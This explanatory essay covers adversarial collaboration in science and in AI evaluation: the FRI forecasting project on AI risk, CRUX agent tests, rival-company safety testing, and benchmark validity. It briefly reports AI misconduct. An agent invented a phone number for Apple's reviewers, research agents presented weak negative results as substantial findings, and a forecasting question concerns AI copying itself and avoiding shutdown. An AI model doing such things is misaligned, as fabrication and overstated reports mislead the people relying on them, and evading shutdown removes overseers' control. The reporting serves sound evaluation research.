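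Hertwig proposed the phrase "bank tellers and are feminists", which he expected to remove the effect. Kahneman accepted the phrase but predicted that the effect would persist. Barbara Mellers, the arbiter, collected the data. Separate groups of students estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fitted one description.

| Description | Experiment 1: one unrelated question added | Experiment 2: no added question | Experiment 3: five added questions and a ranking |
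|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Bank tellers and feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Bank tellers and are feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |

Kahneman was right about the disputed phrase in the first experiment. Hertwig suspected that the added question had distorted the answers, so he removed it in his extra experiment, and the effect vanished. Kahneman thought that people reason more carefully about a single item, so he added more questions in his, and the effect came back. Each man's own experiment supported him. Both had expected the phrase "bank tellers who are feminists" to show no effect, but it did show one in the first experiment.

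Hertwig agreed that ambiguity had mattered less in the first and third experiments, but argued that a researcher can make the effect appear or vanish by choosing the added questions. Kahneman thought those two experiments had conclusively rejected the ambiguity explanation. He admitted that the second experiment had surprised him and suggested how to test the explanation he thought of afterwards. They still disagreed about the theory, and judged the collaboration by its surprises and testable ideas rather than by agreement.

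The third experiment was also the weakest. It had about 40 students per group, and the gap for the disputed phrase was 8.5 people with a standard error of about 4, which only just passes the usual threshold for statistical significance. The students came from Berkeley rather than Ohio State, so the added questions were not the only change. *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (Chandrashekar et al., 2021) reports a pre-registered replication with 1,032 participants. It found the effect for Linda but not for James, the other character in the original study, and no support for Hertwig's explanation. FORRT, which catalogues replications, records the outcome as mixed.

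### Two theories of consciousness

Researchers have since used the method on a much larger scale to test two theories of consciousness. According to global neuronal workspace theory, a person becomes conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it across a wide network in which the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, is central. The broadcast starts with a sudden burst of activity called ignition. According to integrated information theory, consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself, measured by a quantity called phi. The theory's supporters expect to find the relevant network mainly at the back of the brain.

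*An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) describes the preparations. Leading supporters of both theories met neutral researchers in early 2018 and worked out predictions on which the theories differed. They registered two experiments, and six laboratories with no commitment to either theory agreed to run them.

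Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, report the first. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols, each for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. The researchers recorded brain activity with magnetic resonance imaging, magnetic sensors outside the head, or electrodes already implanted in epilepsy patients. For the first two methods, they developed the analysis on a third of the participants, registered its details, and then applied it to the rest. The theories' supporters did not help collect or analyse the data.

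| What they tested | Workspace prediction | Integrated information prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where activity reveals what a person sees | In the prefrontal cortex, for the type of image and its orientation | Best at the back, with no gain from adding the prefrontal cortex | Type of image in both areas. Orientation clearly at the back, but in the prefrontal cortex only weakly and with one method |
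| Activity over time | A prefrontal burst when the image appears and another when it disappears | Activity at the back for as long as the image lasts | A burst at the start but not at the end. Lasting activity in 25 of 657 electrodes at the back |
| Which areas synchronise | Prefrontal cortex, briefly, with areas specialised for faces or objects | Those specialised areas, continuously, with early visual areas | Neither pattern on the registered measure |

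Integrated information theory passed the registered test of activity over time, but the study found no sustained synchrony to support it. Workspace theory's clearest failure was that the burst of activity it predicted when the image disappeared was missing. Insensitive equipment probably doesn't explain this, because the same prefrontal sites responded strongly when images appeared, and other areas responded when images disappeared. Ferrante and colleagues also used a measure of synchrony that was not in the original plan and found brief synchrony, which fitted workspace theory better. They label this result exploratory.

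Both sides explained their failed predictions in the paper's supplement. Boly, Koch and Tononi (2025), writing for integrated information theory, blame sparse coverage, with only 12 electrodes in the early visual areas compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. They also object that the team relaxed its registered rule for choosing electrodes, which the team lists among its deviations. The objection is reasonable, but if the team had registered a minimum number of electrodes, everyone would have known beforehand whether a failure would count.

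Dehaene, defending workspace theory, suggests that participants never paid attention to the image disappearing because they didn't need that information. Under the 2023 protocol, which he co-signed, a second burst should indeed occur only if people consciously detect the change. But the protocol also assumes that participants experience each image for as long as it is on the screen, which Dehaene now doubts. A later preprint, *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace’*, counts the burst at the start as a confirmed prediction and gives the predicted window as 200 to 800 milliseconds. The joint paper gives it as 300 to 500 milliseconds.

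Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner. They follow the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who held that a theory can survive a failed prediction by changing its details, but that a theory that constantly needs such changes is degenerating. On this view, one experiment can't decide between the two theories, and they have yet to publish full results from their second. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to test both theories in monkeys and mice.

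### Saying in advance how far a result should count

Ferrante and colleagues gave some predictions more weight than others, but they had no formula for combining the results and called for one. In 2023, Andrew Corcoran, Jakob Hohwy and Karl Friston proposed a Bayesian version of adversarial collaboration that addresses this. In its simplest form, each side states how probable it considers each possible result, and the ratio of the two probabilities for the observed result determines how much people should change their beliefs.

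Suppose two groups dispute whether a model reasons or merely recalls answers, and agree to test it on reworded questions. Those who think it recalls put the chance that the model's score will drop by more than ten points at 90%, and those who think it reasons put it at 30%. If the score drops that far, the odds that the model recalls should triple, because 0.9/0.3 = 3. Somebody who thought recall was 20% likely should move to 43%, and somebody at 80% should move to 92%. If the score doesn't drop that far, the odds should fall by a factor of 0.7/0.1 = 7, and the same two people should move from their original estimates to about 3% and 36%.

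The calculation also shows whether a test is weak before anyone runs it. If the two groups had put the chance of the drop at 60% and 50%, even a clear result would barely change anyone's mind. A side that fears losing can still state cautious probabilities, but its opponents will see this.

Another group of consciousness researchers, the Intrepid consortium, is using the Bayesian scheme. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* describes one of its experiments, which tests whether differences in the brain's wiring distort perceived space even where neurons are inactive, as integrated information theory implies. The consortium registers the predictions of all the theory leaders, but says this experiment will be most informative about integrated information theory. It has designed other experiments with the rival theories in mind.

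### Disputes that no experiment can settle

Some disagreements are about concepts or arguments, so the sides can't look for a deciding measurement. McQueen and Müller (2026), in *Theoretical adversarial collaboration*, propose a template for these cases, in which one person defends a theory and another criticises it:

1. They identify the theory's weak points and agree what kind of argument would change their views.
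2. The critic states the strongest version of the theory, and the defender checks it.
3. The critic develops objections, and the defender checks that none rests on a misunderstanding.
4. The defender answers with the theory's existing resources. They repeat the last two steps as needed.
5. They finish when the defender concedes that the theory needs new ideas, or when the critic concedes that it doesn't but the defence required a new and non-obvious argument.

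If the defender can answer every objection easily, the collaboration hasn't yet succeeded and there is nothing to publish. A neutral mediator is optional.

McQueen and Müller developed the template through two projects, swapping roles for the second. In one, McQueen defended a proposal that links consciousness to the collapse of quantum states. With a mediator, they worked through a minimal example and found that the proposal needed surprisingly many extra terms in its equations. This is a concrete result, but only the inventors have tried the template so far. The participants also judge whether an argument is new enough, and they get a paper only if they decide it is.

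### An AI tool as organiser

Finding the exact point of disagreement takes a lot of work. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used language models for part of it. People tend to overestimate the share of minority faces in a group of pictures. Two camps disagreed about whether people overestimate it even more when the faces belong to a minority in their own community.

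The models extracted each camp's claims from the published debate, organised them, identified the central disagreements and drafted experiments. The researchers refined the drafts into two pre-registered experiments that varied the ethnicity of the minority faces and of the participants' communities. Participants overestimated the share of minority faces, by more when the same group was a minority where they lived. After seeing the results, the two camps' confidence in the main hypotheses converged.

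Mellers, Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare this with an ordinary adversarial collaboration, so the data may have persuaded both camps regardless of who organised the claims. A comparison would need many disputes, some with the tool and some without, and would have to measure the time each took as well as the change in confidence. The researchers also suggest that a model can act as an impartial observer, but that would be harder to accept in a dispute about AI, where one side may work for the company that built the model.

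### Where the method breaks down

Opponents can usually agree to test only what they can both measure, which may not be what they disagree about. The consciousness researchers could not test phi directly, so they tested predictions about where and when the brain should be active. Dehaene complains that this left the mathematical core of the rival theory untested, and that any physiologist would have predicted lasting activity in visual areas. The first experiment also used only clearly visible images, so it could not compare conscious with unconscious perception, which workspace theorists consider the central question. Two groups of AI researchers who disagree about whether a model is dangerous might similarly settle on a benchmark that neither considers a good measure of danger.

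The losing side can also reinterpret the result, and written predictions only partly prevent this. The consciousness researchers had registered interpretations as well as predictions, and each side still found reasons, some of them good, why its failure was not decisive. In an article discussed in Unsafe Science, Lee Jussim, Cory Clark and their co-authors recommend combining the method with registered reports, which commit both sides to an explicit plan. Readers can at least compare each explanation with what its author agreed to earlier.

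Adversarial collaborations can take years. SciTechDaily's *Epic Brain Showdown Reveals Surprising Origins of Human Consciousness* puts the consciousness project at seven years, and quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth as saying that no single experiment was ever going to refute either theory decisively. A company would probably have retired a language model long before such a slow project published its results. AI tests can be quick, so the negotiation would often take longer than the experiment.

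Finding willing opponents may be harder still. Chris Ferguson, a psychologist who has taken part in a couple of these collaborations, says in the Unsafe Science post that they work best between people who like each other and don't mind being wrong. He doubts that scholars who have spent years trying to destroy each other's work would choose to spend several more working together. Jussim replies that this is a practical difficulty, not an objection in principle. But it affects how much one can learn from successful examples, which come from disputes where both sides were already willing to talk. The Forecasting Research Institute found 22 willing participants for a collaboration on the risk that AI poses to humanity, a subject on which opinions are at least as far apart.

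## What happened when people who disagree about AI worked together?

The 22 people in the Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration barely changed their minds. Half thought there was a serious risk that AI would wipe out humanity or permanently wreck civilisation by 2100, and the other half thought this very unlikely. Over eight weeks of argument in April and May 2023, the concerned group's median estimate of the risk fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe how they organised the project and why they think the gap stayed so wide.

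### Twenty-two forecasters and 33 quick questions

The institute had already found this gap in a 2022 forecasting tournament. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional record in forecasting competitions) put it at 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other. Critics suggested that the superforecasters hadn't taken in the arguments, so the follow-up project gave fewer people much more time.

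The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two subject experts, all of whom had put the risk of extinction below 1%. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, all recommended or approved by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. The participants argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each had a call with someone from the other side. On the calls they had to summarise each other's views before looking for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

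Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 forecasting questions, and participants spent about ten minutes on each. The organisers also developed four questions in more depth, for about an hour's thought. Participants estimated how likely each event was and how high the risk of catastrophe would be if it happened. The organisers then calculated the risk each person's answers implied if the event didn't happen.

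They scored each question by how much its answer should change a person's mind. Let p be the person's current estimate of the risk, c the probability of the event, p₁ the estimate if it happens and p₀ the estimate if it doesn't. The value of information is

c·D(p₁, p) + (1 − c)·D(p₀, p), where D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

D measures how far apart two estimates are. The organisers expressed each question's score as a share of the maximum, which is the score of a question that would reveal whether the catastrophe happens. In their example, someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and the chance that AI will show dangerous abilities by 2030 at 35%. That person would raise their risk estimate to 28% if AI did show those abilities and lower it to 15.7% if it didn't. The question scores about 2% of the maximum, similar to the concerned group's best questions.

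| Event by 2030 | Probability: concerned | Probability: sceptics | Concerned group's risk if it happens / if not | Sceptics' risk if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimate of the risk | 20% | 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
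| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% / 18.9% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| AI solves one of a list of famous open mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 20% / 23.8% | 0.12% / 0.1% |

*All figures are group medians, so those in one row may come from different people.*

The METR question would do the most to bring the two sides together, but mainly if METR did not find the dangerous abilities. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a sceptic at 0.2% and a concerned participant at 22.9%. If METR found the abilities, the concerned participant would rise to 30.5% and the sceptic would hardly move, widening the gap to about 30 points. If it did not, the gap would narrow to about 19 points. The pair's combined probability of a positive finding was 22%, so the expected gap is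 a little under 22 points, about one point less than before. On the organisers' logarithmic scale, the question removes about 5% of the disagreement.

The most useful question for each side was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics would change their estimates if superforecasters became more worried, and the concerned group would do so if alignment researchers became less worried. The median sceptic would ignore the alignment researchers completely. Some popular topics of debate were useless as cruxes, because the median member of either group would not change their estimate at all if US economic growth averaged 4% or if the government made testing compulsory before release.

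### Why the gap stayed open

Rosenberg and colleagues think they can largely rule out misunderstanding, because in a survey at the end, each side's list of the other's best arguments was similar to the list the other side gave. They concede that there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer to reach.

Disagreements about the next few years also explain little of the gap, partly because someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot expect the answer to any question about 2030 to change that estimate much. They cannot consistently see more than a 10% chance of later raising it above 1%, because otherwise it should already be higher.

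The two sides agreed much more about the distant future. Both thought that AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 (the median probabilities were 88% for the concerned group and 90% for the sceptics). Over the next thousand years, the concerned group gave a 40% chance of at least one very bad outcome from AI, such as extinction or the loss of half the population, and the sceptics gave 30%. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450.

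The two groups seem to disagree most deeply about what counts as evidence. The concerned group was willing to rely on multi-step theoretical arguments, while the sceptics distrusted them and started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. A joint experiment can't easily settle this disagreement, but it can provide the kind of real-world demonstration that sceptics said would shift their views.

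Participants weren't very reliable at predicting how their own views would change. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates gave the political response to AI that spring as a reason, although the group had often said that new policies would barely affect its views. The concerned group's median estimate of the risk after two hypothetical, escalating AI disasters was 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question and 17% when they spent an hour, so a crux identified from ten minutes' thought may not be a real one.

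Small shifts may be normal in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed participants and classed about 34% of their answers as reporting a change of belief and 24% as reporting none. The other 41% were more complicated, often describing a better understanding of when each side was right. The forecasting project also produced some of this understanding, since the sceptics and the concerned group now know which evidence the other side would ignore.

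### What has resolved so far

At least one of the cruxes appears to have resolved early, though a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers makes the formal decision. The mathematics question was whether an AI system would be responsible for solving one of the listed problems, which included the Millennium Prize problems, and AI systems did this in 2026. The sceptics had thought this outcome twice as likely as the concerned group had, but neither side considered it important. If they update as they said they would, the concerned group's median will be 20% instead of about 24%, and the sceptics' will be 0.12% instead of 0.10%. Asking the 22 participants again would show whether they do.

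Most of the other questions run until 2030, and the answers may not show whose forecasts about 2100 to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute has already scored 38 of the 172 questions from its 2022 tournament, which had 169 participants. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters had given AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts 8.6%. AI reached that level in 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, and people's accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk.

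The project had opposing camps and precise written predictions, but it was only partly independent. The institute's own staff moderated the calls and worded the final questions. The funder helped choose one side's members, and its researchers would also decide whether AI had caused a catastrophe. The participants did not test any AI systems, so after agreeing on what to watch for, they had to wait.

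### One app, $1,000 and five interventions

CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations) brings together 17 researchers from universities, government, industry and non-profits who have differing expectations about AI. In *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* (2026), Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues explain that they want to give AI agents long, real tasks that cannot be scored automatically. They run each task only once or a few times, let people help the agent past incidental obstacles, and judge the result by reading the logs.

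In the first experiment, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The researchers were less interested in the code than in the forms, privacy policy and review process that followed. The agent built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. The experiment cost about $1,000, of which development and submission accounted for about $25. Most of the money went on checking whether Apple had replied, which the researchers had set the agent to do every five minutes.

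The agent made two errors. It couldn't find login details the team had already given it, so somebody had to step in, and it invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers. The app's sound switch also doesn't work, but this didn't count against the agent because success only required publishing the app.

Kapoor and colleagues intervened five times but counted only one intervention as a failure by the agent. The other four were due to Apple's own requirements, such as having a person approve a login, or to faults in the set-up, such as a scaffold crash. Because the number of failures depends on which interventions count, the team wants evaluators to specify in advance what help they will allow and how much. It also wants them to record when, why and how anyone intervened, and to release the logs so that others can check. The team published its own logs, and warned Apple four weeks before publication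 that spammers might soon submit thousands of apps this way.

These rules make a single run easier to judge, but they don't make it an adversarial collaboration. Two of the researchers designed the task, and 11 of the 17 contributed only feedback on the essay and on the analysis and interpretation of the results. Kapoor and colleagues report no predictions from the members and no arbiter. Predictions would have been easy to add, and they would have served the purpose in the project's name, updating expectations. If each of the 17 had written down the probability that the agent would publish an app with no more than one avoidable intervention, the result would have shown whose expectations needed updating.

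### Letting the authors mark the agent's work

The CRUX team's later study used judges with a personal stake in the answer. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research* describes what the researchers call a shadow evaluation. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central question from each of two unpublished NeurIPS 2026 submissions. The agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for using AI models, more credit for computing, and open access to the web, but it could not look up the findings because they weren't online. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

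The reviewers rejected both papers. One scored 2 out of 6 overall and the other 1 out of 6, and the reviewers rated their own confidence at 4 and 5 out of 5. The agents had done all the engineering without help, and the reviewers gave one paper 3 out of 4 for originality. But the agents tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as substantial findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 budget unspent.

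Reviewers who know that an AI wrote a paper, and who have spent months answering the same question another way, may mark it harshly. The researchers acknowledge this, but argue that blind review also has faults. Two NeurIPS committees that judged the same papers disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and report only the accepted ones.

Two more findings support the authors' verdicts. The agents had sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times without a single acceptance. These reviews raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later found, though it would help to know how often the same AI reviewers accept good human papers. The researchers also repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex scaffold and saw nearly all the same failures.

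A neutral arbiter from outside both teams could reduce the remaining doubt by commissioning a human attempt at the same question, removing the names, and giving both papers to experts who hadn't worked on it. The original authors could grade the papers too, so that readers could see whether their marks differed from the experts'. This would cost far more than the original study, since the human attempt might take months.

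### Rival companies and allied governments

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models for the first time. Each company ran its own internal safety tests on models the other had already released, with some safeguards switched off, and both published findings on the same day in August. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and o3, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

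Each company found strengths as well as weaknesses in the other's models. Anthropic reported that o3 behaved as well as or better than its own models in most of its tests, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at putting developers' instructions ahead of users' requests. In a test of how often models invent facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes.

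Which behaviour is better depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Suppose that, on 100 questions, a cautious model gets 25 right and 5 wrong and declines the rest, while a bolder one gets 45 right and 45 wrong. The bolder model scores higher if a wrong answer loses less than half the credit a right one earns, and the cautious model scores higher if it loses more. The companies could have agreed on that penalty before running the test, but each chose its own tests and scoring. They were competitors, but they hadn't set out opposing claims for the results to decide, and they had no arbiter.

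Government institutes have gone further in designing tests together. The network now called NAAIMES ran its first joint exercise in November 2024, when the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 model. They found that minor differences in method could affect the results. Later exercises covered more languages and also tested AI agents. Because the institutes share a goal and want their measurements to agree, the exercises are good for finding faults in procedure, but the institutes have little reason to look for assumptions they all share.

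| Case | Opposed views | Joint design | Written predictions | Neutral arbiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting collaboration | Yes | Partly: both sides proposed cruxes, and the organisers chose and worded them | Yes, as probabilities | Partly: the organisers moderated |
| CRUX app test | A range of views, but no rival claims | Partly: a small team designed the task | None reported | No |
| Shadow evaluations | No clear camps | Partly: authors supplied the questions and marked the answers | Some expectations, in a survey | No |
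| Anthropic and OpenAI | Competitors, but no rival claims | No: each used its own tests | None reported | No |
| Government joint tests | No | Yes | None reported | No |

None of the five cases meets all four conditions, and no well-known test of an AI system's abilities or alignment appears to meet them either. The forecasting project comes closest, but it tested beliefs about AI rather than AI itself. Some disputes would suit an adversarial collaboration. For example, CAISI and DeepSeek agreed that DeepSeek V4 trailed the leading American models but disagreed about how far, and both could have named the tests they considered fair.

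### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

AI researchers usually try to settle such disputes by publishing replies. In June 2025 Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models (language models trained to write out long chains of thought before answering) on four puzzles that can be made harder step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The models did well with few discs, but with more discs their accuracy fell to zero, even when the researchers gave them the method. The paper presented this as evidence of a basic limit on the models' reasoning.

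Within days Alex Lawsen published a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which named Anthropic's Claude Opus as its first author. It made three objections:

- **Length.** Solving the puzzle with n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and the models had to list them all. Some ran out of space or chose to stop.
- **Impossible puzzles.** In another puzzle, pairs of people cross a river under certain restrictions. With a boat for three, nobody can solve it for six or more pairs, but the Apple team had marked the models as wrong for failing.
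- **Format.** When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves, the models managed 15 discs.

The second objection is correct, but the first, about token limits, can't explain the whole result. If each move takes ten tokens, ten discs need about 10,000 tokens, well within the limit of 64,000, yet the models were already failing at about that size. The third is weak evidence of reasoning, because the program appears in many textbooks and a model could recall it. Lawsen later explained that the reply had begun as a joke and contained mistakes, but by then people were citing it as a refutation.

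In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela and colleagues then reran part of the study. When they used only solvable river-crossing puzzles, models succeeded with over 100 pairs, but models still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs. The results therefore partly supported each side.

None of this distinguishes a failure of reasoning from the effect of strict marking, because an answer counted only if every move was correct. Suppose a model gets 999 moves in 1,000 right, however many discs there are. It will solve eight discs (255 moves) 77% of the time, ten discs (1,023 moves) 36% of the time, and twelve discs (4,095 moves) less than 2% of the time. On a graph, its performance would seem to collapse, although it was just as accurate on each move.

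The two sides could have agreed on a test that asks a model only for the next move in a Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Each extra disc roughly doubles the length of the full solution but makes the next move only a little harder to find. An arbiter would generate random legal positions with 5 to 12 discs, check by computer that each has a single best next move, and keep them secret until the test. The positions would be random because the standard solution follows a simple repeating pattern, which a model could reproduce without working anything out.

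Before the run, each side would write down what it expected and what it would conclude if it was wrong. Those who believe in a basic limit would presumably predict that accuracy falls steeply as discs are added, and those who blame the length of the answer would predict a nearly flat line. They could agree that a fall of more than 10 points between 5 and 12 discs supports the first view and a fall of less than 5 points supports the second. With 500 positions of each size and accuracy near 90%, the standard error of the difference is about 2 points, so chance would seldom move a result from one range to the other. A third condition could present the same puzzle as an unfamiliar story, to check whether the models rely on having seen the Tower of Hanoi before.

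The run would take a few thousand short answers per model, less work than writing either paper. It can still be done, at least for DeepSeek-R1, one of the models in the Apple study, because its weights are public.

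## Does a reproducible finding hold for other models, tasks and real use?

If the two sides in the dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking" ran the Tower of Hanoi test on DeepSeek-R1 and accepted the result, they would settle a question about a model from January 2025. Anyone could reproduce the result, but it might not hold for newer models, other problems or the messy requests people send in ordinary use. NIST, in a list of open research questions, warns that some evaluation results are "unjustifiably generalized beyond the test setting".

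### How old are the models in the studies?

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor measured how far the models in academic papers trail the best ones available. They found 112,303 papers on language models published between January 2022 and April 2026, and kept the 18,574 that tested a named model on an applied task in fields such as medicine, law and education. They compared the most capable model in each paper with the most capable model publicly available on the date of the test, using Epoch AI's capability index, on which GPT-5 scores 150. The median gap was 10.5 points across the 12,668 papers they could score. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 scores 7.9 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released nine months earlier.

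The estimated size of the gap depends on an assumed delay between testing and publication, because only 18% of the papers with readable full text gave the date of the test. For the rest, the researchers followed their registered rule and assumed a delay of 180 days. Assuming a full year cuts the median gap to 3.8 points, and assuming no delay raises it to 14.8. The 746 scorable papers that gave a date had a median gap of 3.5 points, so either the real delay is closer to a year or researchers who record test dates also choose newer models. The finding that the gap is widening by about 4 points a year is more reliable, since it held for every assumed delay and on two other capability scales.

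Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts nonetheless draw conclusions about AI as a whole, with a 95% interval of 47% to 58%, and that the odds of this rise by about 23% a year. For example, researchers might test one cheap model without tools and write in the abstract that language models fail at clinical diagnosis. Among papers on models with a reasoning mode, only 2.2% of abstracts and 21% of full texts disclosed whether it was switched on.

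Registration helped some parts of the audit more than others. The researchers had predicted that papers with negative conclusions about AI would use weaker models than papers with positive ones. They found no such difference, and because the prediction was on record, they could not quietly drop it. Another registered test measured how far each model trailed a better one from the same family. It could not have failed, because it included only papers for which a better one existed, as the researchers acknowledge.

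They did not rerun any of the studies, so nobody knows how many conclusions would change with a better model. Some probably would not, because newer models are not better in every way that matters to users. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by Princeton researchers, describes over 500 benchmark runs with 14 models. Accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, but reliability improved only slightly. Reliability here means whether an agent behaves the same way each time, copes with rewording and can tell when it is likely to fail.

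An agent that solves 70% of its tasks may fail on the same 30% every time, or it may fail on each task three times in ten. Either way, it will score about 70% on every rerun. If the agent always fails on the same tasks, a company could give those tasks to its staff, but if it can fail on any task, the company would have to check all its work.

### What does a benchmark measure?

The chemist who read about the 77% score on GPQA-Diamond needs to know whether four-option questions measure anything useful in a laboratory. This depends on the test's construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence for the claim people base on it. Psychologists developed the idea for traits such as personality, which nobody can measure directly. "Reasoning" and "safety" in AI can't be measured directly either.

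Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, worked with 29 expert reviewers to examine 445 language-model benchmarks from six leading conferences.

| What the benchmark's makers did | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability they wanted to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared it with other benchmarks of similar abilities | 35.2% |
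| Chose at least some tasks by random sampling | 17.1% |
| Reported uncertainty or a statistical test | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Experts would dispute almost half of the definitions. Pairs of reviewers who classified the same 46 papers agreed only moderately, so small differences between these percentages mean little. Still, nearly every paper had at least one weakness.

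The source of a benchmark's questions can limit what a score means in ways that are easy to miss. AIME is an American mathematics contest that students take without calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model's score on AIME problems is therefore weak evidence of how well it handles awkward numbers.

Bean and colleagues also examine GSM8K, a widely used set of school maths word problems. Solving one takes reading, reasoning and arithmetic, and a wrong answer doesn't show which of them failed. They recommend rating how much each problem demands of each skill, and accepting an unevaluated formula as the answer so that calculation slips don't count. They judge GSM8K generally valid as a test of school maths, but are more cautious about using the same scores to measure logical reasoning.

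### From these questions to all questions like them

Even a benchmark that measures the right ability contains only some of the questions its makers could have asked. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes two things a score can estimate. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the fixed set of questions. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all similar questions.

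Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy have different margins of error. In the earlier example of the 77% score, from five passes through the 198 questions, the standard error was 2.6 points for generalized accuracy. It was only 0.8 points for benchmark accuracy, where the only uncertainty comes from the model's own inconsistency. If another model scored 81% under the same conditions, it would almost certainly be better on these 198 questions, but the 4-point gap could be due to chance on the wider pool, unless a question-by-question comparison showed otherwise.

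Evaluators usually estimate generalized accuracy with a plain average. Keller and colleagues recommend a generalised linear mixed model, which in its simplest form is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + u

Here p is the chance that an AI model answers a question correctly, a is the model's ability and u is how easy the question is. The formula is close to the one CAISI used to compare DeepSeek V4 with American models. The method treats the values of u as random draws from a bell curve and estimates the curve's width from the results. It then averages p over the whole curve, which includes questions that nobody has written. This average differs from the chance of answering a typical question correctly. For example, if a is 1, and u is 1 for half the questions and −1 for the other half, the model gets 88% of the easy questions and 50% of the hard ones right. Its accuracy is 69%, but it would get a question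 of middling difficulty (u = 0) right 73% of the time.

Keller and colleagues applied the method to 22 leading models on GPQA-Diamond and two other benchmarks. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, the mixed model gave nearly the same generalized accuracies as plain averages, with narrower margins of error. It also showed differences that averages hide. A group of models scored about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. Each model tended to get a given table problem right every time or wrong every time, while its answers to the same logic problem varied more.

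The narrower margins require more assumptions, and the main one is doubtful. The method treats the questions as a random sample of a pool, but only 17.1% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used random sampling at all. In practice the pool is the set of questions the same authors would have written if they had continued. For GPQA-Diamond that means more four-option science questions, so even a perfect estimate of generalized accuracy would not measure accuracy on the chemist's half-formed questions.

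### Three hundred attempts without a failure

Safety tests are harder to generalise from because the hoped-for result is no failures. Suppose a company tries 300 times to get a harmful answer from a model and never succeeds. If 1% of such attempts produced a harmful answer, the chance of seeing none in 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1% for inputs like those it tested. (Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same limit.) A rate just under 1% could still mean almost 10,000 harmful answers in a million uses.

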